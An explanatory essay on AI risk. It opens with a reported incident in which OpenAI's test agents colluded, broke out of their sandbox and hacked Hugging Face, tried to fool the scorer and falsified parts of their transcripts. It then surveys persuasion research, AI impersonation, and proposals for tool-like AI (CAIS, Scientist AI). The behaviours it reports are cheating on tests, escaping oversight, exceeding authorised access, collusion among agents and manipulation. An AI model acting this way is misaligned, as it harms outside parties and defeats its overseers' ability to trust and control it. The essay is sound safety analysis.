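In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve hidden data. OpenAI ran the agents with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to measure their full ability. It meant to keep them off the internet and separate from each other.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks found a way to leave each other messages, reached the internet and broke into other companies' systems. Their main target was Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. According to IBTimes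 UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be linked to such tests.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated independently. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data without solving their tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the data, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

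The accounts differ on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI emphasises attempts to find solutions online, while METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But some agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" but went ahead to get the solution.

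OpenAI found that an earlier training run had rewarded similar cheating. It also found that the agents rarely gave up and often adopted goals from one another. The scoring may have made this worse. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* reports an analysis by Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors, who noticed that an agent got the same failing score whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating. Suppose success scores 1, honest failure scores 0, and q is the chance of cheating without getting caught. If the scorer subtracts a penalty c for cheating that it detects, the expected score from cheating is

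**q − (1 − q)c**

With no penalty, cheating beats honest failure whenever q is above zero. A penalty above 0.25 makes cheating worse than honest failure when q is 0.2, but the penalty has to be above 9 when q is 0.9. Better detection is therefore more useful than a harsher penalty alone. The July test only measured the agents, so its scoring can't have taught them to cheat, but training with the same flaw could have.

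Human mistakes also contributed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. One of its teams noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't understand how serious this was.

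METR's investigation had limits. The researchers had to use unreliable AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and a small part of the activity was missing from their data. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it disclosed in the text every removal that was important to the conclusions.

Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes another incident, in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while making up and performing example tasks on random web pages. The police system marked the tip as spam. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 cases. No court has tested these claims, and losing control of an agent does not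 necessarily mean that it carried out a successful attack.

People draw different conclusions from the July attack. In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of METR's investigators called it a major warning shot and possibly the last one. According to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, still puts the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe close to zero. The attack is good evidence that agents can cooperate in serious wrongdoing nobody asked for, but much weaker evidence about whether they could resist people for long, because these agents weren't trying to survive or escape permanently.

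### Whether a narrow system could have done the same

Narrow systems also cheat. OpenAI compares the July agents with a well-known game-playing program that learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing a boat race. That program had the same basic fault, but it could only move a boat in a game, so it was harmless.

Narrow software can also do enormous damage to computers. The NotPetya malware of 2017 spread automatically and cost companies worldwide billions of dollars, but its makers chose its methods and released it deliberately. A specialised AI that found software flaws could make such an attack worse, and might find some of the flaws the July agents used.

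A narrow system probably could not have gone from a test question to an attack on Hugging Face. The agents read a research paper, guessed how the scorer worked, searched for passwords, divided up the work and asked each other for help. These steps required different skills, and no programmer had connected them. Breadth and agency therefore make unplanned attacks much more likely, but a narrow system could cause just as much damage if someone planned to use it that way.

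### AI that out-persuades experts

A system that can talk like a person can also influence people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) showed this in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

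The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most returned after about eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
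|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity.

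The AI's main advantage was that it could write more, and faster, than a person could. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants found it more human-like, but it did no better than the coached debaters.

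Participants were bad at telling which claims were false. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with whether they thought their partner had lied, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People trusted the AI partly because it gave them a lot of information, whether or not the information was right.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The study also paid people to read long messages from strangers, which voters rarely do. But a chatbot that people consult every day has many chances to influence them, and its developer can decide which side it argues for.

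### Impersonation and misplaced trust

Fraudsters often need AI that can pass as a person, unlike Hackenburg and colleagues' AI, which didn't have to. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering company, sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with what looked like his senior colleagues. The criminals had faked everyone else on the call. This required AI that could copy faces and voices well, but not general intelligence.

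An agent can also impersonate people without a criminal's instructions. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that its model Mythos 5 had created fake identities during a security test and used them to pressure a real software developer into accepting malware. The test involved breaking into a simulated network. The model was hard to stop even after Anthropic told it that it was dealing with real people.

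People will trust a machine that resembles them only slightly. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist by turning the user's statements into questions. His secretary, who knew it was a program, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Today's chatbots are much more pleasant to talk to and often give good advice, which makes it harder to notice when they are wrong.

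### The moral status of emulations

People might also make the opposite mistake with a brain emulation and ignore a mind that deserves their concern. A language model's claim to be in pain is weak evidence, because the model learned from human writing about pain. An emulation's claim would be stronger evidence, because the emulation would reproduce the processes that lead a person to report pain.

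Experts disagree about whether those processes would involve any experience on a computer. Christof Koch, a neuroscientist, argues that consciousness depends on a system's physical structure, so an ordinary computer running an emulation would feel nothing, just as a computer simulating a storm doesn't get wet. Many philosophers think consciousness depends on the pattern of causes and effects, which an emulation would preserve. Sandberg proposed in 2014 that researchers assume an emulated animal can suffer whenever the original could, and give it virtual painkillers if an experiment would hurt it.

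Copying and speed make the question more urgent. If 1,000 copies of an emulated person ran at 100 times normal speed for one day, they would live through a combined 274 years or so. A cruel or careless experiment could therefore cause a great deal of suffering before anyone noticed. But giving every copy full rights could be dangerous, because someone might win an election by making more copies.

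### Whether human-like AI would be safer

Turchin describes a hopeful theory that any AI able to act well in the human world would have to become human-like. People could then understand it and predict how it might fail. He thinks the theory is probably false, because AI often matches human results by very different methods and makes mistakes that no person would make.

Understanding an agent's language helps people investigate what it did, but it helps much less if the agent can change what they read. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR's researchers could follow the attack because the agents reasoned and wrote to each other in words, which Stockfish doesn't do. But the agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR checked contained small falsified parts.

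A human-like AI might also have human ambition, fear of death and loyalty to its own group. Other people can usually restrain an ambitious person because that person has to sleep, grows old and needs allies. An emulation of a person that could copy itself and think faster than its opponents would escape many of those limits. Choosing a kind and honest person to emulate would help, but nobody knows how the emulation would behave after years with those abilities.

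An AI without human motives could also seek power, because money, access and continued operation are useful for almost any goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the July agents partly illustrate it. OpenAI reports that some of them stopped their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access for the group. But the models had learned from human writing and may have picked up the behaviour from it, so this isn't clear evidence that AI unlike people would do the same.

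Familiarity is therefore a modest advantage, and it helps most in a system with little power. Stockfish doesn't think at all like a person, but it only searches for better positions on a chessboard.

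## Whether specialised tools could replace a general agent

If breadth and freedom to act make AI more dangerous, developers could try to get the benefits of general intelligence from systems that lack one or both. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the most detailed account of how this might work. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, calls his model comprehensive AI services (CAIS).

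### How services could add up to general intelligence

Drexler starts from how people build AI now. Developers choose a problem, decide how to measure success and train a system to solve it. The result is a service, which does a bounded task with limited resources and time. A superhuman translation service might have extensive knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, but it would use that knowledge only to translate the text it was given, and it would stop when the translation was finished.

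AI research also consists of tasks such as designing networks, choosing training settings, writing tests and laying out chips. If AI can gradually automate human tasks, it can gradually automate these too. Each improvement then makes the next one easier to develop, so AI could improve at an accelerating rate without any program rewriting itself.

Developers could also automate the building of new services. If a museum wanted to identify beetles from photographs and no existing service could do it, a development service could collect examples, train a network and test it. The whole collection of services could therefore handle any task that somebody asks for, even though no single service can do everything. "Comprehensive" in CAIS describes the same breadth of ability as "general" in AGI.

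Drexler thinks automating AI research with specialised tools is the most direct path to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. In the more familiar story, a single agent improves its own code until nobody can match it. Such an agent would have to become good at AI development before it became good at everything else, and its makers could use that skill in ordinary research immediately. Building one agent that carries out the whole research process and also acts in the world would be harder and, in his view, would add nothing useful. He thinks advanced AI research could produce a general agent but doesn't need one.

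This is a good argument that services can be built before a general agent, but it doesn't show that the agent would come much later. Drexler hopes people will use superhuman services to prepare defences before anyone builds a dangerous agent. One critic asked why somebody wouldn't connect the services into an agent, or use them to design one, as soon as the services existed. Drexler accepts that services would make such agents easier to build, and he expects someone to build one unless others actively prevent it.

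### One task, many services

Drexler's main worked example is engineering design. Suppose a health ministry wants a small aircraft to carry vaccines to remote clinics.

| Service | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The ministry's request and its answers to questions | A plain description: 2 kg of vaccine, 80 km, kept cold, quiet over villages |
| Specification | The description | Limits that software can check |
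| Design | The limits, and a library of earlier designs | Thousands of candidates, each simulated and scored |
| Criticism | The best candidates | Faults, such as a battery that fails in hot weather |
| Comparison | The candidates that survive | A shortlist with the costs and risks of each |
| Monitoring | Flight records from the finished aircraft | Problems to fix in the next version |

The design service might generate 10,000 candidates, of which 300 meet the limits and 12 survive criticism. The ministry might see the best three and choose one. None of the services needs the goal of getting vaccines to the clinics. Each does its part and stops. Separate development services later use the flight records to improve them.

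Drexler thinks this structure makes AI easier to control, even if nobody understands the networks inside each service. Developers can limit what information a service gets and record which other services it uses. For example, a system that organises food production would normally use services for cooking and delivery, so a request for help making a nerve poison could set off an alarm. Developers can also have separately trained AI critics check each proposal, and keep the critics from remembering earlier rounds, which makes it harder for them to cooperate in a deception.

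Drexler applies the same reasoning to medical research. Other writers have imagined a superintelligent agent that is told to cure cancer and steals resources or kidnaps people for experiments. Drexler would divide the work into modelling cells, planning experiments, comparing funding proposals and running trials. Ethics committees and regulators already oversee many of these activities, and AI could help them by describing how each proposal would affect patients.

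### The case against dividing the work

The hardest part of the vaccine project may be noticing that the clinics need refrigerators more than they need an aircraft. No service in the table is assigned to notice this. Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) argues that many complex tasks are hard to divide among separate services. To write his critique, Ngo, an AI safety researcher, had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and that impression kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

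Ngo argues that people don't know the best way to divide up thinking, so an AI that learns its own internal divisions will probably outperform one whose parts each do a job that people chose and understand. People also use the same mental abilities for most of their work. If a hundred services all need to read, plan and understand what a client wants, it may be cheaper to build one system that does these things and picks up new tasks quickly.

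Something also has to coordinate the services. An overseer that could combine them for any task would need broad knowledge and would have to follow plans over long periods, so it would look a lot like the general agent that CAIS was supposed to avoid. Ngo expects Drexler would divide the overseer into services as well. The disagreement would then again be about whether a divided system can compete with a unified one.

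Companies may also have reasons to remove people from decisions. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategy, the owners may eventually let the AI run the company and tell it to maximise profit. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous. But Drexler argues in his report that the pressure to remove people is weaker than it looks, because an AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options. A response to an approaching missile must be fast, but governments revise their nuclear strategy over years, which leaves people time to choose. This argument seems right for a few slow decisions at the top of an organisation, but it applies less well to the thousands of smaller decisions that together determine what a company does.

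Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, predicted that a single system trained on a whole task would outperform a structured system, made of parts that people designed, given enough data, computing power and model size. Structured systems would do the hardest tasks first because they need less of all three. Unified systems would then replace them on those tasks, while people used structured systems for something harder still. He agreed that structured systems should cope better with conditions unlike their training.

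Drexler replied that a broad job contains many separate tasks, so nobody can train a system on all of it at once. He also thought that skills such as organic chemistry and ancient Greek have few useful connections. Shah suspected that such skills look separate partly because human minds are too limited to find the connections.

Ngo and Shah both accepted much of the model. Ngo thought services could replace people in most mentally difficult jobs well before any single superhuman AGI existed. But he doubted that CAIS described what would come afterwards, the period that worried him most.

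### What language models changed

None of them was discussing anything like ChatGPT. OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early language model, a month after Drexler's report came out. According to *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a critique published more than four years later, the report gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. In practice, they train one large model and adapt it to many tasks.

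In a 2023 review of his own report, Drexler acknowledged that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He thought this partly helped his case, since a developer can turn a general model into a focused service with a little extra training or a good prompt. But it also weakened his argument that putting many abilities into one system would be too complicated. He now thought general agents might be easier to reach than he had expected, and that people would probably build them.

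His main expectations have had mixed results since then.

| Drexler's expectation | How it looks in 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research through ordinary development work | Fits well. AlphaEvolve has improved Google's data centres, and language models write much of the code that AI companies use |
| Trained systems can work without continuing to learn | Fits well. A language model's weights normally stay fixed in use |
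| Many specialised services divide up the work | Fits in part. Specialists lead in fields such as weather and protein structure, but general-purpose models do a wide range of other work |
| There is no compelling reason to build general agents | Fits badly. The leading AI companies compete to sell them |
| Training a system hard on a bounded task keeps it focused on that task | Doubtful since the attack on Hugging Face |

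The fourth row needs a qualification, because Drexler was arguing against agents that rewrite themselves and pursue open-ended goals. He expected people to use agents for bounded jobs, and most coding agents work this way: they fix a bug or add a feature and then stop. But the same agent can do thousands of different jobs, and a user can give it a vague or very long one without asking its developer.

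The last row is a more serious problem for Drexler, who wrote that well-optimised components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on bounded test questions, and attacked it to help them pass. Optimising for a score discourages wasted effort, but it can also encourage harmful actions that raise the score. A bounded task is safe only if the score also counts the damage done along the way, and developers don't yet know how to measure all of that damage.

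### Karnofsky's tools

Drexler was partly predicting what would happen and partly recommending it. Holden Karnofsky had made a simpler recommendation in 2012, when he was running the charity evaluator GiveWell. He thought people who worried about superintelligence had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would best achieve some aim. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool reports it to the user, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it, but leaves the driver free to ignore it if it is unsafe.

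However, a report can also affect the world. A comment under *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* describes a medical AI that predicts how a patient will react to its report and finds that a terrifying one would drive the patient to suicide, which would technically eliminate the disease. The commenter thinks this system is still an agent in spirit, because a real tool would work out its answer separately from how to present it. But the more specifically a tool is defined, the less confident the commenter is that most powerful AI will be tool-like.

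Drexler suggests a way to keep the answer and its presentation separate. Suppose an adviser can recommend one of two plans.

| | Value if the client follows it | Chance that the client follows it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |
| Plan B | 6 | 90% | 5.4 |

An adviser trained to get the best results will recommend plan B, and it can do even better by learning to manipulate clients. If its training instead scores each plan by what would happen if the client followed it, the adviser will recommend plan A and gain nothing from manipulation. This works well where developers can estimate those values, but Drexler points out that companies competing for customers may still prefer advice that people like. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to one of ChatGPT's models because it flattered users too much, and the company partly blamed training that relied on users'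 ratings.

Karnofsky was right that useful tools would come before useful agents. AlphaFold and the AI weather models are tools in his sense, and so was ChatGPT when it came out in late 2022. But general-purpose models didn't remain only tools for long. By early 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were offering agents that could operate a web browser or a programmer's computer.

### Aguirre's three properties

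Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. His essay "Keep the Future Human" (2025) proposes that society refuse to build systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, rather than leave the choice to the market. He thinks most of what people want from AI needs only one or two of these properties.

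AlphaFold is extremely capable at one thing and has no autonomy. A Waymo car acts by itself but only drives. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject and takes no actions is general and capable but not very autonomous. Aguirre wants governments to regulate AI more strictly as it combines more of capability, generality and autonomy.

| System | Treatment under Aguirre's proposal |
|---|---|
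| Weak in all three | Few or no special requirements |
| Strong in one or two | Safety requirements that rise with the number |
| Strong in all three | Developers must show that it is safe and controllable, and are strictly liable for harm |
| Above a limit on computing power | Banned until countries agree to raise the limit |

Strict liability means that a company has to pay for harm its system causes even if it wasn't careless. The proposed limits were 10^27 calculations for training a system and 10^20 calculations a second for running one. The training limit is about 50 times what GPT-4 took. A computer running at 10^20 calculations a second would reach the training limit in about 116 days.

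The proposal is clearer than a general call for caution, and it lets most useful AI continue. Its weakness is that a system can easily move between the rows. A general, capable chatbot lacks only autonomy, which a programmer can add without retraining the model. A developer might meet the requirements for a system with two of the properties, and a customer could then add the third in an afternoon.

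The proposal has more public support than legal force. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. But the statement doesn't mention Aguirre's three properties, so it isn't evidence that the signatories support his plan. No major government has adopted his cap. The European Union and California use computing thresholds, of 10^25 and 10^26 calculations respectively, to decide which developers have extra duties, but these don't stop developers from training larger models.

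### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio wants to build a powerful system that has no goals. In February 2025 he and his colleagues described a "Scientist AI", which would be designed to understand the world and answer questions about it, but not to change it.

The system would have two parts. The first proposes theories that could explain the available data, and the second uses those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. It wouldn't rely on whichever theory looks best, but would average over all of them:

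**P(answer) = Σ P(theory given the data) × P(answer given the theory)**

Suppose someone asks whether a new chemical process will cause a dangerous leak, and two theories fit the data. The first has a probability of 70% and implies a 1% chance of a leak. The second has a probability of 30% and implies a 40% chance. The estimate is

**0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 12.7%**

A system that used only the more likely theory would estimate the chance of a leak at 1%. If a test then gives a result that had a 90% chance under the first theory and 20% under the second, the first theory's probability rises to 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.06), or about 91%, and the estimated chance of a leak falls to about 4.4%. If the factory's limit is 5%, the Scientist AI would have advised against the process before the test and accepted it afterwards.

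Bengio's system would be trained differently from most chatbots. It would treat a sentence in its data as a record of what somebody wrote, not as a fact, so it could estimate whether the writer was mistaken or lying. Its training would reward accurate probabilities regardless of their effect on people. Bengio and his colleagues would also have it answer as if its predictions couldn't influence events. Otherwise it might learn to make predictions that come true because people believe them, such as a forecast of a bank run.

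The calculation is easy with two theories, but there are far too many possible theories about the real world to list, so a neural network would have to approximate the average. Its mistakes could be largest in unfamiliar situations, where a safety system matters most. Training for accuracy alone also might not prevent a very capable network from developing goals.

Even a perfect predictor could become part of an agent. A user could ask it which of a thousand actions is most likely to make money, carry out that action, and ask again. Bengio would prevent people from using the Scientist AI this way, and proposes that it supervise other companies' agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm and block the action if it was too high. The limit would have to be very strict. If it were 0.1%, an agent that took 10,000 actions at that limit could be expected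 to cause serious harm about ten times.

In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea, with about $30 million in funding. In January 2026 LawZero announced a board that includes the historian Yuval Noah Harari. These steps help build the organisation, but they are little evidence that the method works. The important test will be whether a Scientist AI can predict as accurately as a leading language model that cost about the same to train. If it can't, companies will have little commercial reason to use it except as a safeguard.

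### Gwern's argument that tools become agents

The pseudonymous writer Gwern thinks proposals of this kind work against strong incentives. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that an AI confined to giving information will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than one that learns to act by itself. ("Want" is a figure of speech here. The people who build and buy the tools are the ones with a reason to change them.)

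The first reason is economic. If an agent takes 200 small actions an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, checking an hour of the agent's work would take 100 minutes, so one person couldn't keep up with even one agent. A company that drops the checks saves money immediately, while the harm from a rare disaster may come later or fall on somebody else.

Second, choosing what to do helps a system learn. Suppose a laboratory wants to know the melting point of a material to within one degree, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. An AI that can choose each test starts at 500, sees whether the material melts and halves the range every time, so it needs about ten tests. If it has to learn from tests that somebody else ran at random temperatures, it needs about 2,000 to get the same precision on average. Gwern extends this to internal actions, such as choosing which data to study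 and how long to think about a problem. A system can learn to make these choices better through reinforcement learning.

*Tools want to become agents* makes a related argument. When someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses their resources, those resources include the AI itself, which may be the most effective one. The best plan could therefore be to let the AI do the work. A tool could recommend this honestly and without seeking power, and the user might sensibly agree.

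The spread of agents since 2025 supports the economic argument. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, to the general public in May 2025, and reported that its annualised revenue had reached $1 billion by that November and $2.5 billion by the following February. Claude Code normally asks for permission before it changes files or runs commands, but people also use a setting that skips these requests, even though its name includes the word "dangerously".

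Sales don't prove that agents do better work. In a trial by METR in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on average when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but the trial shows that people can adopt something because it feels productive, which would lead companies to switch from tools to agents even where the benefit is small.

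The evidence on learning is more mixed. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a language model by reinforcement learning on problems with answers a computer could check. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Trial and error clearly helped, as Gwern would expect, but the finished model could still be a tool that does nothing except solve problems when asked. The result supports letting AI act during training but doesn't show that AI has to act freely once people are using it.

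Another reply to Gwern is that most of a language model's intelligence comes from predicting a fixed collection of text, and developers add a fairly small amount of agency later. If so, they could keep the predictor and leave out the agency. But the text records people making plans and pursuing goals, so a model that predicts it well has already learned a lot about how to do both. Within weeks of OpenAI opening access to GPT-3 in June 2020, someone connected it to a command line and tried to make it work autonomously.

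There is also some evidence that the layer thickens as training gets harder. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI tends to become more driven as developers train it to be more effective. Its example is OpenAI's model o1, which found that a test was broken, got out of its test environment and fixed the problem. One incident can't establish a trend, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were similarly persistent.

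Gwern's argument applies more to some fields than others. AlphaFold hasn't become an agent, because a biologist who wants a protein's structure gains little from software that also acts. Weather forecasting is in between. An AI that chose where aircraft should measure a hurricane might produce better forecasts, just as choosing its own tests helps in the melting-point example. But a flight takes hours, so a person has time to approve the route. Tools can compete with agents when decisions are few, slow and expensive to carry out, but they will struggle in work like programming, which involves many quick, inexpensive decisions.

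### What enforcement would have to measure

If the market favours agents in much of the economy, keeping AI narrow would require rules, and inspectors would need a way to tell whether companies were following them.

Computing power is the easiest thing to measure, because training a large model takes many chips and a lot of electricity. But it doesn't measure how broad the model's abilities are, so a very large weather model could exceed the limit while a smaller general-purpose model stayed below it. The limit would also become less strict over time. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a system that takes 10^27 calculations today would take about 4 × 10^25 in three years.

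An inspector could test breadth by giving a system many unrelated tasks. This would work for Stockfish but work badly for a general-purpose model behind a narrow product. A bank's chatbot might refuse to discuss anything but mortgages and still have all the abilities of the model it came from. Someone with access to its weights could get it to use many of those abilities again with a little extra training. The inspector would therefore have to try adapting the system as a determined user would, then test it, and a failed attempt wouldn't prove that the abilities were gone.

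Narrow systems pose a problem because people can join them together. A service that makes plans and another that carries out single steps may each pass inspection, but a short program that passes messages between them creates an agent. A company with 100 services has 4,950 possible pairs and more than 160,000 possible groups of three, so nobody could test every combination. Drexler admits that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

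Inspectors might do better to look at the connections between services. They could ask which program decides what the services do next, how many steps it can take without a person's approval, and whether it can spend money, use passwords or start more copies of itself. Cloud companies and banks already keep records of much of this. A rule could require a named person to approve any action above a certain cost, or require the shutdown of any system that starts copies of itself without permission. Such rules apply to how people use AI, so they would cover a general-purpose model and a collection of narrow ones equally.

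These checks work only if the AI runs where inspectors can examine it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run it privately, remove its restrictions and connect it to other tools. Rules about permissions could still protect the banks and companies that such a system tried to use, but they couldn't keep the system narrow. Countries would also have to trust each other's inspections. Ngo thinks that unified agents will eventually overtake collections of services, and that we shouldn't rely on global coordination to stop people from building such agents. Drexler is more hopeful, because the same services that make agents easier to build could also help governments find them.
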